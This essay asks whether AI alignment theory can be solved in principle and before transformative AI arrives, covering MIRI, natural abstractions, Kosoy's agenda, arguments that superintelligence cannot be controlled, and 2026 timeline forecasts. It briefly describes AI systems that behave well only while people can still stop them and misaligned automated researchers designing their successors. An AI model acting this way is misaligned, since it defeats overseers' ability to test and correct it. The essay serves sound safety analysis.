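# Can alignment theory be solved in time? Solvability in principle and the deadline set by transformative AI

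## Alignment theory and the researchers who continue it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. AI companies work on it largely by trial and error. They train a model, watch how it behaves and correct what goes wrong. Alignment theorists use definitions and proofs to study what it means for a machine to have a goal, and what would justify confidence that the goal is the intended one.

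In an interview with Will Petillo, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy explained why she thinks trial and error will not be enough to align AI. Human values are a narrow target among all the goals a mind could have. Enough blind optimization will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution produced the human brain, but nothing comparable pulls those agents towards human values. Correcting mistakes also works only while people survive them. Kosoy doubts that smaller failures will give reliable warning of large ones, because a trend measured on today's systems can break when the systems change, and without a theory nobody can tell where it will break.

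The theory she has in mind belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, reasoning and agency, meant as a basis for alignment. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research, lists agency, optimization, decision theory and abstraction among the concepts the field tries to make precise. Kosoy uses "agent" broadly, for anything that has goals, learns detailed models of its world and uses them to make long-term plans, which includes humans and would include aliens.

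Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Alignment theorists more often write about "smarter-than-human AI" or "superintelligence", which are different thresholds. In each case, the worry is that somebody will build such a system before anyone knows how to align it.

### An agent inside its own world

One problem from agent foundations shows what this research is like. How should an agent reason about a world that contains the agent itself?

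*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces its subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sits outside the game, sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy has neither advantage, because she lives inside the world she wants to change and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it.

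Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. The standard model of an agent like him is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It discards the programs that its observations contradict and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across the rest. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, and none of the computable environments it considers can contain it.

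Emmy cannot reason this way even in principle. She is smaller than her world, so no complete and accurate model of it fits in her head. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out the wrong ones, but Emmy's list doesn't include the true world.

Her choices are also hard to define. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, it assigns zero probability to taking the five. The usual way to evaluate taking the five is to compute the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it, P(outcome | five) = P(outcome and five) / P(five), but here that is 0/0, which is undefined.

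An agent that reasons by formal proof can still choose the smaller amount of money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between five dollars and ten. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the program always takes the five, because it can prove the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If it found a proof of this statement, it would take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the program can prove this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical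 logic from 1955, says that whenever a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement. A proof therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the five the action that a proof triggers. A program that treats the two bills alike would still have a problem, because its choice would depend on the order in which it looks for proofs. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "what would happen if I did otherwise" for an agent that can predict its own behaviour, even when the choice is as simple as this one.

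Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that any basic question about agency matters for AI safety. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI that people design without it is probably too weak to protect anyone from dangerous systems. An AI that has it, without anyone knowing why or how, will probably miss the small target of human values. The argument depends on two premises, that the target is small and that protection requires a powerful agent. Someone who doubts either will find the five-and-ten problem less urgent.

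### What MIRI tried

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, did much to start this line of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then examined that assumption and concluded that he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. According to its mission and strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the institute mainly built up communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking from about 2006 to 2012, made agent foundations its focus in 2013, and shifted its main effort in 2017 to new research directions that involved much more engineering.

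In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the push begun in 2017 "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was referring to the later, engineering-heavy programme, though people sometimes take the remark as a verdict on agent foundations, which MIRI went on supporting on a smaller scale.

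After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI changed course again in 2023. It made policy its first priority, above all an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and used public communication to pursue that goal. It continued research at a lower priority. MIRI said it made the change because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers were more receptive to its warnings than it had expected.

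Other researchers have continued the theoretical work. The two programmes that matter most here are successor programmes, meaning that they continue the aims of MIRI's early research under other leadership.

### Natural abstraction

John Wentworth and David Lorell study which concepts different minds would share. To make an AI care about the health of a tree, for example, people must be able to find something inside the AI that represents the tree. If the AI's concepts can't be translated into human terms, it may have no such representation.

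*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a translation must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about what they observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if hers meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once the variable is known, the separate parts of the data carry no further information about one another. The second, redundancy, is that each part of the data is enough on its own to work out the variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. It can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no information about another chunk far away.

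In the proof, Bob's hidden variable also has to explain how the parts of the data are related, so it must contain whatever any two parts have in common. Alice's variable is something they have in common, so Bob's must contain it, whatever the rest of his model is like. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition is enough, because Bob might use one part of the data as his hidden variable, and Alice's would then have to be recoverable from that part alone. The results still hold if there are small errors in the conditions. However, they assume that the two agents make the same predictions and split the data into the same parts, and for some data no variable meets the conditions.

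In *The Plan* (2023), his account of where the research is heading, Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that, under training or evolution, certain structures inside a system come to match the natural abstractions in its environment. With such a theorem, researchers would know which parts of a neural network to treat as its concepts, which they now have to guess. They could then build a "pragmascope", an instrument that measures which structures in an environment a wide range of minds would recognize as things. To align an AI, they would look among its concepts for one that captures what people want and make that concept the target of the AI's search for plans. This last step works only if advanced AI systems contain a general-purpose search process that researchers can redirect, which Wentworth treats as an open question.

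Wentworth also wants definitions that hold up under pressure, modeled on those in information theory. A device's stray radio signal can have zero correlation with the secrets inside and still let a clever eavesdropper extract them from subtler statistics. If the signal has zero mutual information with the secrets, no eavesdropper can learn them from it, however clever. He would like an equally robust definition of "what people want". The grand theorem is only his medium-term goal, and several problems come after it, including corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

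### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's programme starts from AIXI and tries to fix its shortcomings as a model of realistic agents. Such agents have limited computing power, live among other agents, and may care about things they never observe directly, such as how many people suffer from malaria. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory that covers all this and yields guarantees about how well an agent learns, using mostly learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning.

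Other agents cause what theorists call the grain of truth problem. Two players each try to learn the other's strategy, assuming it belongs to some known class. But a strategy good enough to learn against everything in the class may be too complicated to belong to it. In that case, at least one player faces an opponent they had ruled out from the start, just as the truth was missing from Emmy's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) claims to solve a general version of the problem for agents embedded in their world, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still describe the search for a general and natural class as open.

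Kosoy's own approach to this problem, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. The agent assumes the worst about the rest. The measure of success is regret, the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward that someone who knew the correct partial description from the start could have guaranteed. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds played, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the agent has learned. Kosoy and Pathak prove such a guarantee for a simple family of repeated choices, with an algorithm that also runs in a reasonable time, and they call the result a small step.

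A finished theory would define an aligned agent precisely and provide an algorithm, with a proof that the algorithm meets the definition under stated assumptions. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where some proofs assume conjectures that are unproved but have strong evidence behind them. A provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday, and someone would likewise have to check that the assumptions of an alignment proof hold for the real machine. Kosoy's candidate design, Physicalist Superimitation, is so far a hypothesis. It describes an AI that would work out which computations the universe is running, identify the one that is its user and infer the user's values from it.

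There is also a gap between such a theory and the systems that companies build, which rely on deep learning. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. She hopes either that someone will develop one that fits with her theory, or that her theory will lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning. If neither happens, engineers could design real systems by analogy with simple ones that theorists have proved safe, although an analogy gives much weaker assurance than a proof.

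She now works on the agenda at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In an undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought money for a third researcher and wrote that the group had spent about $400,000 over the previous year.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was "fairly optimistic" that her agenda leads to a solution, though she found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. Wentworth expects the natural-abstraction part of his view of alignment to hold up. But MIRI, which worked on these questions before either of them, thinks the field is very unlikely to move quickly enough.

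## What "solvable in principle" and "solvable in time" mean

A problem is solvable in principle if a solution exists and human researchers could find it, given enough time. It is solvable in time if they can find a solution, check it and make it usable before the deadline. The deadline is the date after which a solution no longer helps because somebody has already built the dangerous system.

The second claim includes the first, since nobody can solve an unsolvable problem by any date. The chance of success in time is therefore a product:

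P(solved in time) = P(solvable) × P(solved in time | solvable)

Someone who is 90 per cent sure that alignment is solvable, and who gives researchers a 10 per cent chance of meeting the deadline if it is, should put the chance of success at 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1). Becoming certain that a solution exists would raise this only to 10 per cent, while doubling the chance of meeting the deadline would raise it to 18 per cent. But someone who gives alignment a 1 per cent chance of being solvable should put the chance of success no higher than 1 per cent, however fast researchers work.

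### What counts as a solution

The first factor depends on what people count as a solution. *A Cursed Problem*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines the task as getting useful work from an artificial superintelligence, reliably and without causing a catastrophe. The definition includes usefulness because safety alone is easy to achieve; even a sponge is very safe, as Yudkowsky notes in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* similarly requires that people be able to obtain a significant portion of the benefits that superintelligent agents could provide.

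How safe the system has to be is a separate choice. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carries out one decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Kosoy, by contrast, wants a proof, under stated assumptions, that an algorithm meets an exact definition of alignment. Someone could consistently believe that Yudkowsky's version of the problem is solvable and Kosoy's is not.

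Some versions of the alignment problem can never be finished, so nobody could solve them by a deadline. *Alignment is infinite* describes one of these, the "big" problem of making things go well forever as minds keep finding better ways of thinking. The essay contrasts it with "small" problems, such as creating one system that is smarter than humanity and fine to create. It calls this small problem quite solvable, partly because humanity next year will itself be such a system. That example shows that a slightly smarter system can be acceptable, but it gives little reason to think that people can build an acceptable AI far beyond their own abilities, which is the small problem that MIRI and its critics argue about.

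### Solvable, but not in time

Yudkowsky grants in *AGI Ruin* that alignment is solvable in principle. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky compares the missing ideas to an advance in neural networks. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes training signals back poorly through many layers. The ReLU, which leaves positive inputs alone and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. Its formula is just max(x, 0), but the field took decades to discover, test and adopt it. He thinks researchers will still be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids when superintelligence arrives.

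The comparison is a good reason not to assume that people can rely on a solution just because one is possible, since even a one-line solution can arrive too late. But it is weak evidence that alignment has a solution, because people tell such stories only about problems that somebody solved. *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes researchers for typically asserting solvability in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, and rarely explaining what they mean.

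Yudkowsky says that human science could solve alignment with a hundred years *and unlimited retries*. According to the book's supplement, in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble under those conditions. But with three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, it would very likely settle on a wrong answer. The supplement gives the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, until Galileo's telescope showed moons going around Jupiter. Astronomers survived their mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the observation that refutes a wrong theory about superintelligence would also kill the people who hold it.

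"Given as long as they needed" therefore has to include as many attempts as researchers needed. Otherwise, Yudkowsky and Soares would not clearly count as believing that the problem is solvable in principle. In reality, researchers can't try again after a fatal failure, so the second factor in the product depends on more than speed. Suppose researchers have a 0.5 chance of finishing a theory before the deadline, and a finished theory has a 0.2 chance of working on the first dangerous system. The second factor is then 0.1. Removing the deadline could raise it to at most 0.2, unless the extra time also made the theory more reliable.

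This causes some difficulty for MIRI, which wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, yet whose leaders think three centuries of theory would probably not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer, according to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, is that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before it attempts technical alignment.

The printed book's central claim, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is narrower than its title. It concerns a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, which leaves room for other techniques and a better understanding. In *The Problem*, MIRI likewise expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects it describes, but treats them as a long-term hope that is not realistic for systems in the near future. How hard the problem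 is remains open, and a Lawfare review of the book lists this among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle and perhaps cannot.

### Solvable, and perhaps in time

Researchers in the successor programmes, including Kosoy, also believe alignment is solvable, but they are less sure than MIRI that it is too late.

A reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 update was more definite, and thought it possible that people could solve technical alignment, or at least clear up much of the confusion about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists were in a similar position. They spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of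 the key ideas of special relativity, never took the last step, which Einstein then took quite suddenly.

The history shows that a field can look stuck shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often stuck fields have one, because the reader chose cases that ended well. Physicists could also test relativity without risking everyone's life, so the comparison doesn't address the worry about retries.

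Another commenter, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, recalled that it was overconfident then about solving alignment quickly, and thought it was probably overconfident now that alignment is hard. The commenter put the chance of losing most of the future's value through an alignment failure at about one half, and thought this more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development.

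### The case that no solution exists

Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science, denies the first claim. He argues that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, which would make the deadline irrelevant. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* presents his conclusion as established fact and applies it to alignment as well as control.

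The argument begins with the claim that to control an AI, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, which he co-wrote, Yampolskiy says that nobody can do this. Today's systems are black boxes, so neither people nor the AI can explain why it produces a particular output. No one could accurately and consistently predict what a superintelligence would do to reach its goals, even if they knew those goals.

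The point about black boxes applies to current technology and is weak evidence about what a different technology or a better theory would allow. The point about prediction is more likely to hold up as technology changes, because someone who could foresee every move of a much stronger chess player could play as well as that player. But alignment may not require this kind of prediction. A beginner who can't guess a single move of the chess program Stockfish can still predict that it will win, from knowing what it aims at. If people knew that a superintelligence aimed at what they wanted, they could be similarly confident in the result without foreseeing the steps. The hard part is establishing what it aims at, and Yampolskiy's point about prediction does not show that this is impossible.

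Other researchers have tried to prove impossibility from the theory of computation. They start from the halting problem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same limit applies to other properties of what programs do, including safety. Suppose a safety checker could decide, for every program, whether it would ever do something unsafe. Given a harmless program that may or may not stop, one could write a second program that runs the first and, if it stops, performs an unsafe action. The second program is unsafe exactly when the first one stops, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker can exist.

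*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that people can't make a superintelligence safe. It explains that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for *every* program, while engineers need to know about the particular program they are going to run. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write software so that it is easy to verify, and they have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly.

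The paper that CSER was answering tries to rule out this reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own operation, so that guaranteeing its safety would mean guaranteeing the safety of every program. CSER replies that engineers could in principle design a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, and a system that ran arbitrary programs for no reason would hardly count as intelligent. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program by hand, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. The assumption is less far-fetched for AI agents that write and run their own code, although developers can restrict what code an agent may run.

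CSER's reply refutes the impossibility proof but does not show that anyone can build a verifiable superintelligence. Today's AI models are very different from software built for verification, because developers write only a learning algorithm, and training produces a network whose workings they understand poorly. CSER concedes that complex programs can be hard to predict in practice and can have unintended consequences.

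In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the sceptics that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. Any such proof relies on a description of the world that may be wrong. For example, a circuit diagram may imply that no program can change a protected memory cell, but in a "rowhammer" attack, an attacker rapidly changes the cells on either side, which disturbs the protected cell electrically and can alter it without writing to it. If solving alignment required certainty about the physical world, it would be impossible, but so would making computer memory safe. Yudkowsky, Soares and Kosoy do not ask for that certainty.

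Another doubt is whether human concepts are adequate for judging what a superintelligence could do. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had once been able to align humans with their interests. Humans have options that ants could never have thought of, and ant concepts would be of little use in saying which are acceptable. A superintelligence may likewise have options that fit human concepts badly. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on translating between minds doesn't settle this, because it assumes that both minds make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would presumably make better ones than humans do. Conitzer's analogy doesn't prove that alignment is impossible, but the difficulty it describes would remain even if engineers could verify every line of the program.

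### What failure so far shows

MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, and nobody has solved it since. This failure is evidence about both factors in the product, but it affects them differently, as an example with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose we start by assuming that alignment is equally likely to be solvable quickly, solvable slowly, or unsolvable. Suppose also that the chance researchers would have succeeded by now is 0.8 in the first case, 0.05 in the second and 0 in the third. Since they have not succeeded, we can update using Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of failure by now in that case, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

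| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of failure so far | Product | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable quickly | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.09 |
| Solvable slowly | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.44 |
| Unsolvable | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.47 |

The probability that alignment is solvable at all falls from 0.67 to 0.53, while the probability that it is solvable quickly falls from 0.33 to 0.09.

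Now suppose the deadline allows one more period of the same length, with the same chances of success. Before the failure, the estimated chance of success in one such period was 0.67 × 0.43, or about 0.28. After it, the estimate for the next period is 0.53 × 0.18, or about 0.10. Most of the drop comes from the second factor, the chance of success in that period if a solution exists. It is therefore a mistake to infer "impossible" from "too late", because a long record of failure can make success by a given date very unlikely while leaving an even chance that a solution exists.

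The result depends heavily on how much research there has been. If only ten to twenty people have tried an original approach, even an easy problem might still be unsolved. If the first chance of success is 0.2 instead of 0.8 and the others stay the same, the three probabilities after failure are about 0.29, 0.35 and 0.36, close to their starting values. The commenter who hoped for a solution within ten years made this kind of argument. To draw a strong conclusion about speed from the failure, MIRI has to argue that the attempts so far were a fair test.

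Further failure would gradually count against solvability too. With the original numbers, a second unsuccessful period would reduce the probability of "solvable quickly" to 0.02 and raise that of "unsolvable" to 0.51. After that, the evidence would accumulate slowly, because a hard problem and an impossible one look almost the same for a long time.

### Hard cases

If a theorist completes and checks a sound proof a year before the deadline, but the company that builds the first superintelligence ignores it, researchers have still solved alignment in time by the definition above, because the solution was usable. The chance that the solution prevents a disaster is the earlier product multiplied by a third factor, the chance that developers use it. If that factor is 0.5, the earlier 0.09 becomes 0.045.

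*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, officials would hear competing assurances from many companies and have no reliable way to tell a real solution from a fake one. They would probably struggle to keep refusing permission when they couldn't say exactly what understanding was missing, especially since the people who want to race ahead have money, power and status. Even a correct theory arguably doesn't count as "checked" if only its inventors can recognize that it is correct, because the people who decide whether to build the system should have good reason to believe it.

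Other theories might improve the design or testing of AI systems but leave the main problem open. Researchers would then not have solved alignment in time, though they might have lowered the risk. The product measures only the chance of a full solution, so a low value is not by itself a reason to stop the research. But a partial theory could also bring the deadline closer if, as the same essay argues, most work that helps people aim an AI also helps them make it more capable, and the gain in capability probably comes first.

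A solution might also work only for systems too weak to be dangerous. This would not count as solving alignment, which has to hold for AI more capable than its developers. *AGI Ruin* argues that it would not save anyone either, because another developer would build a stronger system within months or a few years. Yudkowsky thinks the first developers must align an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one.

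People might also mistake a solution of this kind for a complete one. *AI as a science* compares testing an AI in the laboratory with making Bob mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for everything its early users could measure, and it still works for putting a satellite into orbit, but it fails for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Similarly, a theory of alignment could pass every test on weaker systems and fail on more powerful ones.

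Yudkowsky's objection to weak systems assumes that nobody can stop other developers by agreement. MIRI's present policy aims to make such an agreement possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. As long as such an agreement held, a method that worked only for weaker systems would be enough for the systems people were allowed to build.

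## The deadline and whether it can be moved

Whether alignment theory comes too late depends on when the deadline falls, and people who argue about the date often have different events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events that "timelines" can refer to, including when somebody builds a system with certain abilities, when AI takes over AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A theory of alignment has to be in use before that last point. Nobody knows how to recognize it in advance, so forecasters instead predict when AI will have certain abilities.

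The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of milestones that ends with superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A superhuman AI researcher arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating" AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

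These milestones may follow one another quickly, because each speeds up the research that leads to the next. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model puts one year between the automated coder and superintelligence. The gap grows to 1.75 years if the setting for how fast AI improves at judging which research is worth doing is lowered to his colleague Eli Lifland's estimate. If a company lets misaligned automated researchers design their own successors, the real deadline could be when those researchers arrive. Someone who expects automated researchers to finish the theory would put the deadline later, but not much later on these figures.

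Theorists have to finish earlier still, because engineers need time to put the theory into practice. If the dangerous system arrives in 2032 and the engineering takes two years, the theory has to be ready by 2030. But the engineering could take longer. Kosoy's plan goes from theory to low-risk experiments, and back to theory if the experiments reveal problems. If each round takes a year and has an even chance of success, the work takes two years on average, but there is a one-in-four chance that the first two rounds fail and it takes longer. If the finished theory called for new algorithms in place of deep learning, engineers might first have to make them as capable as the systems already on sale.

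### What the forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In January, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the project expected superintelligence around 2034. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo saw an even chance of the automated coder existing by mid-2028, and Lifland by mid-2030. These dates moved only slightly earlier in August. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

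Their main reason was a report on the AI company Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent.

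The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The article also reports METR's warnings that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Zvi thinks the chance of such a system in 2027 is somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

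OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the researcher as a model that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may completely fail to meet this target.

Other forecasts are much later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also handle physical tasks such as assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.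 Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could become dangerous without meeting this standard, so these dates may be well after the deadline. The survey was also conducted before METR's report.

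The table counts the years left for theory from the start of 2027 and sets aside two years for engineering.

| Forecast or target | Event | Date | Years left for theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | None |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Almost 4 |
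| Superforecasters | AGI, by the panel's definition | 2047 | 18 |
| Expert panel | AGI, by the panel's definition | 2050 | 21 |

A theory that takes five more years to develop would come too late for the first four dates but well before the last two. One that takes twenty years would be in time only for the experts' date, and one that takes thirty would be too late for all of them.

These are single dates, but every forecaster is unsure when the system will arrive. If someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the dangerous system arrives after 2039, a theory that needs ten years has up to a 20 per cent chance of being ready. MIRI can therefore be nearly certain that it is "too late" only if it is very confident that the dangerous system will arrive soon, that the theory will take much longer than ten years, or that a finished theory would fail on the first attempt.

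### Proposals to move the deadline

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They don't cover whether governments or companies could do so. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. MIRI's proposed halt would have no fixed end date.

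Kosoy also wants to halt as much work on AI capabilities as possible outside the alignment process, as part of what she calls the conservative metastrategy. Meanwhile, theorists would develop the mathematics of agents until they could propose an alignment method with high confidence, putting off results that make AI more capable for as long as they could. They would test the theory in ways that would do little harm if it were wrong, and return to the mathematics whenever a test went badly. Finally, they would deploy an "AI defense system" to prevent others from building unaligned AI or to disable any they built.

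Kosoy contrasts this with the incrementalist metastrategy that the leading companies say they follow, in which they make an AI more capable by any means, align the new version, check it, and repeat. She objects that each advance can leak to less careful developers before anyone has aligned it. The check is also unreliable, because an AI might behave well only as long as people can still stop it. And a sudden leap in capability could make the previous alignment method useless. She thinks her own approach would hold up better if the halt only partly succeeded, since theoretical results usually need further work before anyone can use them to build dangerous AI.

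Kosoy and MIRI disagree about how to use the time. Yudkowsky wants to make people smarter first, a plan Kosoy calls the "transhumanist metastrategy". She thinks that greatly enhancing adults is harder than aligning AI, that selecting for intelligence before birth would take too long, and that changes to the brain might alter people's values in ways that are hard to detect. But she accepts that work on enhancement and alignment could proceed in parallel. She also thinks that postponing transformative AI forever, the "butlerian" option, would mean giving up enormous benefits, and that, without advanced AI to help them, people would have to keep others from building it.

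The most detailed timetable is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote a little of the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, move existing chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, and set a common ceiling on AI capabilities. They would raise the ceiling quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s with AI at about the level of top human geniuses. The pause would last about ten years. These AIs would spend it working on alignment in closely guarded data centres, although the plan's guess is that they might be trustworthy enough to take over some government powers by around 2040. AI would do most of the research during this pause, unlike in Kosoy's halt.

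Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much less. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He hoped the slowdown would gain "an extra year or two".

### What a year or two is worth

Suppose the superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027. A two-year delay would move its arrival to the end of 2029. If engineers need two years, theorists would have to finish by the end of 2027, which would give them one year, while a one-year delay would give them no time.

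How much a later deadline helps depends on how the research progresses. A deadline in 2032, for example, leaves three years for theory. In one model, the theory takes between ten and forty years, with every finishing date in that range equally likely. In the other, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody finds the missing idea and finishes the theory.

| Extra time | Chance of finishing if it takes 10 to 40 years | Chance of finishing at 5 per cent a year |
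|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14% |
| 2 years | 0% | 23% |
| 10 years | 10% | 49% |
| 30 years | 77% | 82% |

Two extra years add nothing to the chance of finishing the theory in time in the first model, and nine percentage points in the second. If alignment needs decades of sequential steps, Amodei's proposal would therefore do little to help finish the theory, though it would help more if what's missing is one good idea. Neither model includes the chance that AI speeds up work on the theory, or that a finished theory fails in practice.

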